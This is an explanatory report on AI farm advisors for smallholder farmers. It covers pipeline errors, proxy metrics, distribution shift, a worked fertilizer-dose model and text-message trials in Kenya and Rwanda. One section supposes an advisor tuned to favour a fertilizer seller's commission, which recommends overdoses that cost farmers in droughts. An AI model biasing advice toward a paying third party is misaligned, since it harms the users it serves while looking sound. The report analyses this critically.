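# Aligning AI farm advisors with smallholder welfare when conditions change

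## Smallholder farmers and the AI systems that advise them

A smallholder is a farmer who works a small plot, usually under two hectares (about five acres), mostly with family labor. The world has more than 570 million farms, most of them family-run and under two hectares, according to *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026). Since about 2023, governments, charities and companies have offered smallholders AI farm advisors, which use a language model, an image classifier or both to answer questions by phone call, app or WhatsApp. These advisors should be judged by whether their advice leaves the household better off, including in seasons unlike the ones their makers had data on.

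A smallholder's year depends mostly on a few decisions. Before the rains, she chooses a crop and variety and decides whether to buy seed or use her own. Then she decides when to plant, which she cannot undo. She decides how much fertilizer to buy, often with borrowed money, and later whether to spray for a pest and with what. At harvest, she either sells immediately or stores the crop and hopes for a better price. Where there are only one or two rainy seasons a year, she has to wait months to correct a mistake.

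Large farms face the same choices with more protection against losses. *An Agronomist in Every Pocket* (Pethe, 2026) points out that farmers in the United States have federal crop insurance, soil surveys, weather stations and a credit system built for them. A bad recommendation therefore costs them part of a year's profit, and an insurer or lender may cover some of that. Many smallholders have little or nothing to fall back on, and their families often depend on the lost crop for food. Bad seasons are not rare. The OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* (2026), which announces a $60 million program of weather and crop-disease forecasts, cites a study of six African countries in which adverse climate events hit about a third of sampled plots in a typical year and cut national crop production by 29% on average.

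### Extension and its shortage of agents

Agricultural extension services bring knowledge to farmers, traditionally through agents who travel from farm to farm. India has about 200,000 active public agents, or about one for every 1,150 farmers by Pethe's calculation. The Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations recommends one for every 750. Kenya has about one agent for every 5,000 farmers, while the recommended ratio is one for every 400. A Kenyan agent who visited two farms every working day would need ten years to see every farmer once. Collis and colleagues cite fewer farmers per agent, including 1,000 in Kenya, but the Kenyan figure comes from a 2012 government document.

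Averages overstate the service small farms get. According to Pethe, government agents in India reach only 10% of farm households and are 22 times more likely to reach a large farmer than one with less than a hectare. They also reach women, farmers on dry land and farmers in remote places less often.

Neighbors and agro-dealers fill part of the gap. Agro-dealers are shopkeepers who sell seed, fertilizer and pesticide, and their income depends on what they recommend. Only about 42% of Indian agricultural households got technical advice from any source during the main season of 2019.

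Much of the appeal of AI farm advisors is their low price. The nonprofit Digital Green says its AI advisor, FarmerChat, costs 33 rupees per farmer a year, while in-person advice can cost 3,300, according to Rural Voice's *Digital Green's AI Farming Assistant Crosses 10 Lakh Users*. The World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* reports a smaller saving, from around $5 to under $1, for tools that combine AI with human advisors. On either estimate, a ministry can afford a chatbot even if it has no budget for more human advisors.

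### One question through an AI advisor

Between late 2023 and early 2025, five groups of organizations built AI advisors for Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar with money from the Gates Foundation. Collis and colleagues found that all five had roughly the same design, which they illustrate with an imagined bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, in a year when the rains are late. She calls the service and asks in Swahili for the best time to plant her beans, but doesn't mention the late rains, which are the reason she is calling.

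A speech recognition model turns the recording into text. Models that transcribe ordinary speech well make mistakes with farm vocabulary. In one Hindi case from the project, the model transcribed a farmer's "mushraum" (mushroom) as "machchharon", and the service searched for advice on mosquitoes. Background noise also causes errors, and one team added a separate program to remove it.

**Translation into English.** Most of the agricultural documents are in English, so a second model translates her words. Hindi speakers spell the word for paddy rice "dhaan" or "dhan", and two of the best translation systems available to the teams translated some of these spellings as money. Results are worse for smaller languages. For Gikuyu, which millions of Kenyans speak, three of the partner organizations recorded more than 500 farmers and trained the best speech recognizer then available for the language,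 but it did poorly when joined to a translation model. The likely cause is a small mark over the letters u and i. Models write it in different ways, which changes the translation, although a Gikuyu reader can understand either form.

**Classification.** The system labels the question as one about beans that needs weather data. Devex reports that FarmerChat's developers have had to map thousands of local crop names, collected from over 10 million queries, onto one standard vocabulary. If a name is missing from such a list, the system can match the question to the wrong crop.

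For weather questions, the system requests a forecast from an outside provider. A correct forecast can still mislead a farmer. If rain arrives on Thursday as predicted and three dry weeks follow, a farmer who planted on Friday loses her seed. The OpenAI Foundation describes the same problem in South Asia, where a false start to the monsoon leads farmers to plant too early. The farmer needs to know whether the rain will last, which is harder to predict than whether it will rain this week.

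**Document retrieval.** In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers from documents fetched for the question instead of from its training alone. For the caller in Embu, the system fetches planting advice and crop calendars for Kenya. Most of the teams had libraries of dozens of sources, some with more than 100, largely manuals from research institutes and government agencies. Staff had to check the libraries by hand because they can contain outdated guidance or lack a crop, and the search can return the wrong passage from a good document.

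**Composing the answer.** The language model combines the forecast and documents into a reply. It can hallucinate, producing a fluent statement with no basis in the documents. It can also lack information about the farmer's situation. Agronomists on the project struggled to write test questions with one correct answer each, because the right answer often depended on what grew on the plot before, how much fertilizer the farmer had already applied, and which inputs she could find and afford. The Embu caller's sentence includes none of this. FarmerChat's second version, released in the summer of 2026, asks the farmer one or two clarifying questions before it answers, according to Digital Green's *FarmerChat V2 is here, and farmers are asking more than ever* (2026).

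The system translates the reply into Swahili and converts it to audio, and the farmer hears it 5 to 8 seconds after she spoke. This is relatively fast. One team cut its average delay by a factor of 25 and still ended just below 10 seconds. Telephone replies also have to be short, which leaves little room for the conditions on which good farm advice depends.

These errors compound. If each of the eight operations succeeded 95% of the time, and failures were independent, only about 66% of questions would get through without a fault. Newer models that take in speech directly and reason in Swahili or Hindi remove some of the handovers, and so some of the chances to confuse words such as "mushroom" and "mosquito", but they don't correct an outdated crop calendar. The basic pattern was still in use in 2026. The World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026) describes MahaVISTAAR-AI,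 the chatbot of the Indian state of Maharashtra, which translates the question if necessary, searches documents from research institutes and the government, and returns a short answer for the farmer's district with its sources attached.

### Alignment, proxies and three kinds of shift

A farmer can get bad advice even when all eight operations work. Pethe imagines a Kenyan woman who photographs her maize after a bad year. The app correctly identifies fall armyworm, a caterpillar that devastates maize across Africa, but it recommends a chemical spray she cannot afford, so the diagnosis does not help her.

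An AI farm advisor is aligned to the extent that its advice promotes farmer welfare, which is how well the household lives over time, including its income, risk, food, labor, health and debt. A misspecified objective is a goal that differs from what the system's users need, such as maximum yield. The last bag of fertilizer may cost more than the extra grain will sell for, and a farmer who bought it on credit still owes the money if the rains fail. Farmers themselves may not put yield first. The International Food Policy Research Institute's *Selling more rather than growing more* (2026) reports that farmers valued digital advice for its help with selling.

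Nobody can measure welfare after every phone call, so developers and funders use a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as yield, adoption of a practice, user ratings or number of queries. Counts of registered users or downloads are weak proxies because, as the survey firm 60 Decibels (2025) warns, they do not reflect what farmers experience. Digital Green prefers the number of questions each farmer goes on to ask, reasoning that a farmer who asks a second and third question found the first answer useful. That is often true, but she may also be asking again because the first answer was unclear. A developer who uses this number to choose between two versions of an advisor could therefore pick the worse one, because its bad answers keep farmers asking.

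Distribution shift is a separate problem that can lead an advisor to give bad advice even when its goal is right. It is any difference between the conditions in which developers built or tested a system and those in which farmers use it. To distinguish three cases, let x stand for everything the system receives (the question, the photo, the place and date), a for the action it recommends, and y for the resulting outcome for the household.

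An advisor's inputs can shift toward cases for which its developers had little data, such as a crop absent from the training set, an unfamiliar dialect, or photos from a cheaper phone. Machine-learning researchers call this covariate shift, and it can be present from the first day. NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy institute, reports on its page *How Bharat-VISTAAR Is Connecting 140M+ Farmers to Smarter Agriculture* (2026) that researchers caution that many models were trained on data from industrial farming and work less well on rain-fed plots where several crops grow together.

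When conditions change, some crop problems can become more common while looking the same as before. Suppose ragged holes in maize leaves appear in 80 of every 100 fields with armyworm and in 20 of every 100 without it. In a quiet year, with armyworm in 5 fields out of 100, a photo of ragged holes means armyworm about 17% of the time. In an outbreak that reaches half the fields, the same photo means armyworm 80% of the time. An image classifier that still uses the quiet year's odds during the outbreak will wrongly advise many farmers to wait.

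In what researchers call *concept shift*, the link between action and result changes, so P(y | x, a), the chance of each result given the situation and the action, is different. For example, the pest evolves resistance and last year's pesticide stops killing it. Or the price of fertilizer doubles, or the price of maize halves, and a dose that used to be profitable now loses money. The classifier still identifies the pest correctly, so testing its accuracy on photos would not reveal the change.

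In principle, developers can spot the first two from their own logs, which show odd words, poor transcriptions and sudden runs of questions about one pest. The Rockefeller Foundation describes FarmerChat's 10 million queries as a record of how farmers' concerns shift. A changed link doesn't show up in the logs, because farmers ask the same questions as last year and the system gives the same answers. The error appears only in the field or at the market, where most advisors collect no data.

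The bean farmer in Embu has this last kind of problem. A crop calendar summarizes which planting dates led to which harvests over many years, and she is calling because this year's rains have broken that pattern.

### How many farmers use AI advisors in late 2026

FarmerChat has grown fast. Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026) reported over 1 million users in February 2026. In July, Digital Green reported 1.7 million, across six countries and sixteen languages. By September, the OpenAI Foundation, one of FarmerChat's funders, reported over 2.1 million.

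It is less clear what counts as a user. Devex reported the February milestone as downloads. Digital Green estimates that roughly one in five people who download an app never open it. Of those who open FarmerChat, 56% to 60% now ask a question, depending on the country, up from 37% to 45% before the new version came out in the summer. These figures imply that fewer than half of downloads lead to any questions. Rural Voice reported in August that the app had passed 1 million users and 3 million queries in India since October 2024, or about three queries per user in nearly two years.

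Government figures also need careful reading. India launched Bharat-VISTAAR, a national AI advisor, in Hindi and English in February 2026. Farmers can reach it from any mobile phone by dialing 155261, according to the Free Press Journal. In November, the state of Telangana moved to offer it in Telugu, according to the Telugu news outlet Andhrajyothy (2026). NITI Aayog credits it with more than 140 million "farmers connected", but the same page estimates that India has 110 million land-owning farmers and gives no count of calls or questions. Maharashtra's MahaVISTAAR-AI has been downloaded more than 3 million times.

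An older government chatbot, Kisan e-Mitra, began as a help line for a farm subsidy, so its traffic is weak evidence of demand for crop advice. The government's Press Information Bureau reported that it had answered over 9.3 million queries by December 2025 and was handling more than 8,000 a day. In spring 2025, Construction World's *Kisan e-Mitra and IoT-Enabled Systems Boost Agricultural Productivity* had relayed a ministerial figure of 9.2 million queries and 20,000 a day. Even the lower daily rate would have added well over a million queries between the two reports, so at least one of these numbers is wrong or measures something different. Registration numbers are also a poor guide to use. Prokerala's *Kisan Sarathi connects nearly 3 crore farmers with digital advisory services* (2026) reports that Kisan Sarathi, an advisory service with human experts, has 29.5 million registered farmers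 and has handled 1.92 million queries in five years, or about one query for every fifteen farmers.

The AI advisories that reach the most farmers are messages they receive without asking. AI-based weather advisories reach 52.8 million Indian farmers, a minister told parliament in July 2026, but the government had not yet comprehensively assessed how its AI services affect farming, according to IndiAgri's *AI reaches over 5.28 crore farmers, but Centre yet to assess impact* (2026).

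Africa is further behind. The World Bank estimates that in many countries south of the Sahara, fewer than 10% of farmers use any digital farm technology. FarmerChat operates in Kenya, Ethiopia and Nigeria. Virtual Agronomist, a WhatsApp service that draws up nutrient plans, covered over 350,000 plots in seven African countries when the World Bank wrote about it; FarmerChat had only 460,000 users at the time. Governments are starting to build their own services. In October, Whitehead (2026) reported in *Lesotho Developing AI Chatbot to Advise Farmers* that the country had one in development.

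## What an advisor should aim for: a model of the farmer's decision

We need to define good advice before we can judge an advisor, because counts of users and queries do not measure the quality of its advice. Choosing how much nitrogen to put on a maize field is simple enough to work through with numbers, and it raises most of the difficulties.

Nitrogen is usually the nutrient that limits maize most, and farmers often buy it as urea, a granular fertilizer that is 46% nitrogen by weight. Take a farmer with one hectare whose harvest follows this rule:

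Y = 1500 + 20N − 0.1N²

Y is her maize harvest and N is the nitrogen she applies, both in kilograms. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from a trial. I chose them to keep the arithmetic easy, but their size is realistic. Her harvest runs from 1,500 kg without fertilizer to a peak of 2,500 kg, and allAfrica's *AI Offers Promise for Agriculture, but Smallholder Farmers Risk Being Left Behind* (2026) puts yields in many parts of sub-Saharan Africa at 2 to 3 tons per hectare. The first kilogram of nitrogen adds about 20 kg of maize. Each further kilogram adds a little less, until at 100 kg the next one adds nothing.

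### From the highest yield to the best dose

An advisor built to maximize yield would tell the farmer to apply 100 kg of nitrogen. But if maize sells for $0.25 a kilogram and nitrogen costs $1.50 a kilogram, each kilogram of nitrogen has to add at least 6 kg of maize to pay for itself, and beyond 70 kg it adds less. The last 30 kg would cost her $45 and bring in maize worth $22.50.

Even 70 kg is too much if the rains may fail. Suppose that in three years out of ten a drought wipes out the crop's response, so that she pays for the nitrogen and gets nothing for it. Her average gain, compared with using none, is

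G(N) = 0.7 × 0.25 × (20N − 0.1N²) − 1.50N = 2N − 0.0175N²

This is highest at about 57 kg, where she gains about $57 on average (that the two numbers match is a coincidence). In a good season she comes out $118 ahead, and in a drought she loses the $86 she spent. More generally, the best dose is

N* = 100 − 5w / ((1 − q)p)

where w is the price of nitrogen, p the price of maize and q the chance of drought. The 100 and the 5 describe how the crop responds on her soil, which is what agronomists study and what extension manuals contain. The other three quantities can change every season.

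The formula also applies only if she can pay for the full dose. With $45 in cash she can buy only 30 kg. That is about half the dose, but it brings an average gain of $44, more than three quarters of what the full dose would bring, because the first kilograms bring the largest gains. Telling this farmer to apply 57 kg is bad advice. She may decide that fertilizer is not for people like her, or she may borrow. At 20% interest for the season, it makes sense to borrow enough to apply up to about 49 kg in total. Borrowing that much adds $6 to her average gain, but after a drought she owes $33 on top of the $45 she has lost. If the lender charges more than 63%, borrowing lowers even her average gain.

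### When prices change

If the price of nitrogen doubles to $3, the best dose falls to about 14 kg, and a farmer who follows the old advice of 57 kg loses about $28 on average. In a good season 57 kg still earns her about $33, so she could follow the advice for several years without noticing the problem, until a drought cost her $171.

Fertilizer prices do jump like this. The World Bank's fertilizer index more than doubled in 2021. In April 2026, after the closure of the Strait of Hormuz held up exports from the Middle East, urea passed $850 per metric ton, up 80% since February, according to the World Bank's *Fertilizer prices surge as Strait of Hormuz disruptions tighten supplies*. By September it had dropped to $408, below its February level of $472, according to the International Fertilizer Development Center's *Fertilizer Crisis Response Bulletin #36* (2026). Between February and September,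 diammonium phosphate, another common fertilizer, rose from $627 to $801, and maize rose by around 14%. If shop prices had followed, the doses in a table written in February would have been too high in April, and those in a table corrected in April would have been too low by September.

Advice on when to buy fertilizer could go wrong in the same way. A survey described in IFDC's *Fertilizer Crisis Response Bulletin #30* (2026) found that farmers who bought early mostly had enough, while those who waited for lower prices ended up paying more. But buyers who could wait until autumn did well. IFDC's *Fertilizer Crisis Response Bulletin #34* (2026) reported in October that the lowest urea offers in India's next import tender were around $352. Whether waiting was good advice that year therefore depended on the planting season.

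But shop prices often do not follow the world price. Exchange rates, freight, financing and distribution can keep them high after the world price falls, according to IFDC's *Fertilizer Crisis Response Bulletin #38* (2026). Governments also subsidize fertilizer. When the international price of urea had risen by about 60%, Rwanda raised its subsidy from 30% to 45% so that farmers would pay at most 20% more, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In the example, a 60% rise cuts the best dose from 57 kg to 31 kg, but a 20% rise cuts it only to 49 kg. A farmer who still applied 57 kg after the 20% rise would lose about $1. In August, Kenya lowered the price of a subsidized 50 kg bag from 2,500 shillings to 2,000 to help farmers recover from drought, according to Capital FM's *Kenya* (2026). This raised the best dose for farmers who bought those bags.

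An advisor that tracked only the world price would have been wrong about both countries. An advisor needs the price in the farmer's own shop that week, and the easiest way to learn it is probably to ask her.

The chance of drought can also change. In November, IFDC warned of a higher risk of poor rains across much of Southern Africa in the coming season. If q rises from 0.3 to 0.5 and prices stay at their original level, the best dose is 40 kg, and the average gain from 57 kg shrinks from $57 to $16.

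### What a commission does to the advice

So far the advisor has had the right goal and has only lacked information. Suppose instead that a fertilizer seller pays for it. The seller earns a 10% commission, and the developer tunes the advisor to give a dollar of commission five times the weight of a dollar of the farmer's gain. At the original prices it now maximizes

G(N) + 5 × 0.10 × 1.50N = 2.75N − 0.0175N²

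and recommends about 79 kg. The seller collects $3.30 more per hectare. The farmer's average gain drops by about $8, and her loss in a drought rises from about $86 to about $119.

| What the advice aims for | Dose (kg) | Harvest in a good season (kg) | Gain in a good season | Loss in a drought | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest yield | 100 | 2,500 | $100 | $150 | $25 |
| Farmer's gain plus weighted commission | 79 | 2,456 | $120 | $119 | $49 |
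| Highest profit if the rains are good | 70 | 2,410 | $123 | $105 | $54 |
| Highest average gain | 57 | 2,315 | $118 | $86 | $57 |
| Highest average gain with $45 in cash | 30 | 2,010 | $83 | $45 | $44 |

In a good season, the farmer who takes the seller's advice harvests more than she would with 57 kg and earns about $2 more. The advice leaves her worse off only in droughts, when most people would blame the weather.

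This kind of bias is also hard to distinguish from the effect of outdated data. If the price of nitrogen doubles and the commission stays at 10%, the same advisor recommends 57 kg, which was the best dose before the price rose. A regulator who saw it still recommending 57 kg could not tell whether the developer had failed to update the price or was favoring the seller. To find out, she would have to see what the developer trained the advisor to maximize, or change the price and the commission separately and see how the advice changes. To judge whether real sellers distort their advice this much, we have to look at the evidence on agro-dealers and other sellers who give advice.

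### Risk, labor, health and food

Average gain is still a poor measure of welfare for someone who can be ruined by one bad year. A fuller objective is

W = E[u(c)] − aL − bH − fF

Here c is what the household has left to live on after paying for inputs and repaying loans, and E is the average over good and bad seasons. The function u rises more slowly as c grows, so losing $50 in a bad year hurts more than gaining $50 in a good year helps. L is the labor the advice requires, H the expected harm to health and F the expected shortage of food. The weights a, b and f measure how much each of these matters to this household.

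Risk alone can greatly change the best dose. Suppose the farmer has no other income, a drought also halves the 1,500 kg she would harvest without fertilizer, and u is the logarithm of c, so a given percentage loss hurts equally at any income. Her best dose is then about 29 kg, roughly half the dose with the highest average gain. An agronomist who saw her apply 29 kg might mistake her good choice for a lack of training.

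Labor lowers the best dose in the same way as a higher nitrogen price. If the work of spreading the nitrogen and bringing in the larger harvest costs the farmer the equivalent of $0.30 for each kilogram applied, the best dose drops from 57 kg to 49 kg, as it does after a 20% price rise. Her labor costs more in weeks when she could be earning wages elsewhere.

Health matters more in decisions about pesticides than in decisions about nitrogen. A pesticide can save maize worth more than its price and still be a bad choice for a family that sprays it by hand without protective clothing.

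Food matters because a family whose harvest fails has to buy food, usually when everyone else is buying it too. A crop that earns less than maize but survives drought may therefore serve the family better.

This objective covers only one season. In the survey reported by IFDC, some farmers responded to the 2026 prices by prioritizing nitrogen and cutting phosphate and potash. That can be sensible for a year, but it could deplete the soil if it continues.

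No developer can set these weights once for millions of households. An advisor can avoid some of the problem by telling the farmer what each option would mean for her. For example, if the rains fail, she loses $86 with 57 kg and $45 with 30 kg. She can then judge the risk for herself. VoxDev's *Customised information improves agricultural extension uptake in Nigeria* (2022) describes a trial that gave farmers this kind of information.

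### Where the usual proxies go wrong

Yield, one of the proxies that developers use in place of W, is a good guide when the better choice costs nothing extra, such as when a farmer chooses between two planting dates or two varieties at the same price. It misleads when farmers have to pay for the extra yield. In *Profitability of Fertilizer*, Beaman, Karlan and colleagues (2013) gave free fertilizer to women rice farmers in Mali. According to J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials on poverty, the value of their output rose by 17% in one group and by 31% in the group given the full grant. But the women also used more herbicide and hired more labor, and the researchers found no evidence that profits rose.

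Adoption, the share of farmers who do what the advisor recommends, is cheaper to measure. Funders like it because it gives a cost per result. Pethe reports that Digital Green's older video program spent about $3.50 for each farmer who changed a practice, compared with about $35 by other means. But adoption is a good measure only when the recommended practice is good for the farmer. If an advisor tells the farmer with $45 to apply 57 kg, she counts as a failure if she buys 30 kg, which is her best option, and as a success if she borrows at 70% interest to buy the rest. In 2026, farmers in a study of Ghana, Kenya and Morocco reported cutting their doses, delaying purchases and in some cases switching to crops that need fewer inputs. The choices of those who faced higher prices roughly matched the model's recommendation, but an adoption survey would have recorded these farmers as ignoring advice.

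Farmers usually rate an answer within minutes of hearing it, months before they know how the advice turned out. These ratings help identify replies that were confusing, slow or in the wrong language, but they also reward an advisor for agreeing with the farmer or sounding too certain. Ratings collected after harvest help less than one might expect, because they mostly reflect the weather. In the example, farmers who followed the seller's advice would be slightly more satisfied after a good season than those who followed the best advice.

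Unclear answers raise engagement by prompting repeat questions, but farmers also ask more when things go wrong. A pest outbreak or a price jump will increase the number of queries whether or not the advisor handles it well, so a developer who tracks engagement could see it peak when the advisor is performing worst.

Expert-judged accuracy is apparently the most rigorous of these measures. Agronomists write reference answers or grade the advisor's replies against official guidance. This works for questions whose answers don't depend on money, such as which insect is in a photo or how long to wait between spraying and harvest. For questions about doses, the guidance itself may be wrong for the farmer. *How High are Rates of Return to Fertilizer?* (Duflo, Kremer and Robinson, 2008) reports field experiments with maize farmers in Kenya. One way of using fertilizer earned an average return of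 36% over a season, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Understanding Technology Adoption*. But J-PAL's *Rates of Return to Fertilizer* reports that the agriculture ministry's official recommendation was unprofitable for the average farmer in the sample, so an AI advisor that repeated it would have scored full marks for accuracy while giving that farmer unprofitable advice.

Combining several proxies doesn't necessarily help, because they can all miss the same problem. In a good season, the seller's 79 kg gives a higher yield and more profit than 57 kg, and satisfied farmers would probably adopt it and rate it well. A developer would have to follow household income through at least one drought to see that it was the worse advice.

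### Whether farmers filter out bad advice

A defender of imperfect advisors could reply that none of this matters much, because farmers don't have to follow a chatbot's advice. They know their own fields, talk to their neighbors and have ignored bad advice from officials for generations.

This is partly right. The farmers who cut their doses in 2026 could see the price in the shop and knew without an app that they couldn't afford the usual amount. In the model, even a little skepticism also helps a lot, because the loss from a wrong dose grows with the square of the error. If a farmer believes 57 kg is right, hears 79 from the seller's advisor and settles on the midpoint, 68, she loses about $2 on average instead of $8.

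But she can do this only if she already has a good idea of the right dose, in which case she had little need to ask. If a farmer who has never used fertilizer gets good advice but moves only halfway from zero to the recommended dose, she applies about 28 kg instead of 57 and gives up $14. Skepticism costs her more than it saved the experienced farmer. The Kenyan experiments suggest that this happens. J-PAL's summary gives the poor fit of the official recommendations as one reason farmers may not use fertilizer at all. If so, farmers who rejected a bad recommendation also gave up a return of 36%.

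Experience may not correct the error either. In the example, a farmer's gain from fertilizer varies by around $100 from season to season because of drought alone, while the seller's advice costs her $8 on average. If she used only one dose each season, she would need more than 2,000 seasons of each to detect that difference by the usual statistical standards. Testing both doses side by side every season would reduce that to about 30 seasons, if the two plots were otherwise identical. Real fields are noisier than this. Beaman and colleagues concluded from their Mali results that fertilizer's effect on profit is small compared with everything else that affects profit, which may make it hard for farmers to learn how much they gain from fertilizer.

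Farmers are therefore good at catching errors they can see before they spend money, such as an outdated price or a dose they can't afford, but poor at catching a modest overdose, a wrong estimate of the odds of drought or a hidden commission. A developer who relies on farmers to catch mistakes will mostly hear about the first kind.

### When many farmers follow the same advice

The example has treated prices as fixed, which is reasonable for one farmer but can be badly wrong for a whole district. Suppose no farmer in an isolated market uses fertilizer, and an advisor then persuades half of them to apply 57 kg. In a good season the total harvest rises by 27%. If the price falls in proportion, maize drops from $0.25 to just under $0.20 a kilogram. A farmer who followed the advice now earns $370 after paying for her nitrogen, down from $375 before the advisor arrived. Her neighbor who ignored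 it earns $295. Farmers who use fertilizer have no reason to stop, since they would earn even less without it, but every farmer is poorer than before.

This is an extreme case. Where traders can move maize to other towns, the local price barely falls. Households that eat their own maize lose less than these figures suggest, and families who buy maize, often the poorest, benefit from a lower price. Still, the example shows that "farmer welfare" can hide a conflict between farmers who sell maize and farmers who buy it.

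It also shows how a randomized trial can mislead. If researchers had offered the advisor to a random half of the farmers in this market, they would have compared $370 with $295 and reported a benefit of $75, when the true effect on the farmers who got the advice was a loss of $5. To measure the effect on prices, they would have to offer the advisor in randomly chosen markets and compare those with markets that didn't have it.

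Advice about when to sell is even more vulnerable to its own effect on prices. If an advisor correctly predicts that maize prices will peak in April and tells a few hundred farmers to store their crop until then, those farmers profit. If it tells everyone, the extra maize sold in April prevents the high price. This is concept shift caused by the advisor's own advice. The past prices used to train a model don't include a year in which so many farmers acted on the same forecast.

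Farmers who follow the same advice also make the same mistakes. Farmers who choose their own planting dates spread them over several weeks, so a false start to the rains harms only some of them, and the others can lend seed or food. If one service gives a whole district the same date and the date is wrong, everyone has to replant at once and the shops run out of seed. An advisor could reduce this risk by recommending different dates within a range to different farmers, though the average farmer would do slightly worse in a normal year.

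## Randomized trials of text and voice advice

In the fertilizer example, good advice was worth tens of dollars a season to a farmer who followed it. Phone advice is worth much less on average, because most farmers who get it don't change what they do. Economists had measured this in randomized trials for more than a decade before language models could answer a farmer's question. Researchers assigned the service by lottery, so they could attribute later differences between the groups to the service. Most of the results below are intent-to-treat effects, which are averages over all farmers offered a service, including those who never read the messages.

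### Six text-message programs in Kenya and Rwanda

The largest set of trials covers about 128,000 maize farmers. In *Digital Information Provision and Behavior Change* (2025), Fabregas, Kremer and colleagues combined six experiments from 2015 to 2019, five in western Kenya and one in Rwanda.

All six programs promoted agricultural lime, a cheap powder that makes soil less acidic. Maize grows poorly in soil with a pH below 5.5, which is common in these areas, but only 7% to 12% of the Kenyan farmers surveyed had ever used lime. About a third of the farmers who got no messages knew that lime was a remedy for acidic soil. Four of the programs also recommended fertilizers, mostly kinds that few of the farmers used, such as urea spread when the maize is already growing.

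Three organizations sent the texts. The Kenya Agriculture and Livestock Research Organization (KALRO), a public agency, sent 21 over a season, including two about lime and three about fertilizer. Innovations for Poverty Action worked on two programs with Precision Development, a nonprofit that runs phone advice services, and they used soil tests from each farmer's area to decide whether to recommend lime. One Acre Fund, a social enterprise that trains farmers and sells them inputs on credit, ran the other three programs and sent between one and ten texts before its clients placed their orders for the season.

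The researchers wanted to measure what farmers bought without relying on their memory. One Acre Fund had its own order records. In the other three programs, farmers in both the treatment and control groups received coupons for 15% to 50% off lime and fertilizer at local shops, and the shops recorded who redeemed them. One coupon offered a choice between 10 kg of lime and a bar of soap, so farmers with no cash could still show which they preferred. Because both groups received the same coupons, the discounts don't bias the comparison, but the results from these three programs reflect demand at prices lower than farmers normally pay.

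| Program | Farmers | Followed lime advice without texts | Change with texts (percentage points) | Odds ratio (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KALRO, Kenya | 773 | 11% | −1.1 | 0.87 (0.53–1.42) |
| Innovations for Poverty Action and Precision Development, first program | 1,897 | 24% | +1.7 | 1.15 (0.86–1.54) |
| Innovations for Poverty Action and Precision Development, second program | 5,890 | 30% | +3.1 | 1.31 (1.10–1.56) |
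| One Acre Fund, Kenya, first program | 4,884 | 10% | +3.4 | 1.38 (1.14–1.67) |
| One Acre Fund, Kenya, second program | 32,572 | 32% | +2.4 | 1.15 (1.08–1.22) |
| One Acre Fund, Rwanda | 82,873 | 4% | +0.6 | 1.17 (1.04–1.32) |

Where the soil tests gave no reason to use lime, a farmer who bought none counts as having followed the advice.

Across all six programs and all recommended inputs, the texts multiplied the odds that a farmer followed a recommendation by 1.22, with a 95% range of 1.16 to 1.29. The figure was 1.19 for lime alone and 1.27 for fertilizer. The texts raised the share of farmers who followed a recommendation by about 2 percentage points.

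### How an odds ratio of 1.22 becomes two farmers in a hundred

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Across the six programs, about 13% of farmers who got no texts followed the lime advice, so the odds were 13 to 87, or 0.149. Multiplying those odds by the odds ratio of 1.22 gives 0.182, which corresponds to 15.4% of farmers. At this baseline, the odds ratio therefore means that about 2.4 more farmers in every hundred followed the advice, not 22 more.

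For any starting share p, the new share is

p′ = 1.22p / (1 + 0.22p)

The same odds ratio adds only 0.8 percentage points to a starting rate of 4%, as in Rwanda, but 5 points to a starting rate of 50%. Fabregas and colleagues preferred odds ratios because a single ratio fitted all six programs reasonably well, while the changes in percentage points varied with how many farmers already used lime. That is a good statistical reason, but a ministry deciding whether to pay for texts needs the percentage points, because they show what share of farmers changed what they did, about one in fifty.

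The number is so low partly because many farmers missed the texts. In the four programs with a follow-up survey, 54% to 92% of the farmers in the treatment groups remembered getting farm advice by text. But meeting farmers in person did not achieve much more. KALRO also held field days, where farmers could look at test plots and talk to experts. These raised lime purchases by about 4 points and cost around $9 for each farmer who came.

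### Fading after one season

Some farmers received texts for one season and then none. In the next season, their odds of following the lime advice were 1.06 times those of the control group, and for fertilizer the ratio was 1.08. Neither ratio is clearly different from no effect or from the first season's effect, so the fading is likely but not certain. Farmers who received texts again in the second season kept buying lime, with an odds ratio of 1.29.

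The texts raised the share of farmers who knew that lime treats acidic soil by 8 percentage points. But their effect on purchases did not last beyond a season, and it was no larger among farmers who had never heard of lime, which suggests that the texts did not work only by teaching. Fabregas and colleagues concluded that they worked partly as reminders, by bringing lime to mind when farmers were deciding what to buy. Alternatively, some farmers may have tried lime and seen too little benefit to buy it again. The success of the second round of texts counts against this, but without harvest data it can't be ruled out.

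Farmers did not buy more lime when they received more elaborate messages. Those who were told how acidic the soil in their area was bought about as much as those who got a general text. Appeals to neighbors' behavior, appeals to the farmer's own abilities, and calls from a field officer all made little difference. A second text increased purchases, but a third, fourth or fifth did not increase them further. Only 13% of farmers offered a call asked for one, and fewer than 1% of One Acre Fund's farmers rang its hotline.

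Most AI farm advisors wait for a question, but the East African farmers mostly ignored the chance to ask for more information. They responded to short messages sent unprompted at the right time of year.

### What farmers reported and what they bought

In four of the programs, researchers also asked farmers whether they had used lime. The survey answers showed a larger effect than the purchase records. In the second program run by Innovations for Poverty Action and Precision Development, which recruited customers of agro-dealers, the texts raised the share of farmers following the lime advice by 3.1 percentage points according to the coupons and by 7.4 points according to the survey. In their first program, the figures were 1.7 and 4.0 points, as Fabregas and colleagues report in their online appendix. In One Acre Fund's first program, they were 3.4 and 5.0 points. Across the four programs,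 the odds ratio was about 19% higher in the surveys than in the purchase records.

Some of this gap may be lime that farmers got elsewhere. About a third of the farmers in the agro-dealer program were also in One Acre Fund's programs and could order lime there. But farmers who reported using lime without redeeming a coupon were more often unable to name the shop where they got it. Of those who did name one, 17% named a shop that had no lime in stock at the time, compared with 9% of other farmers. Some of them probably gave the answer they thought the interviewer wanted. Fabregas and colleagues expect the true effect to lie between the two measures and use the lower one.

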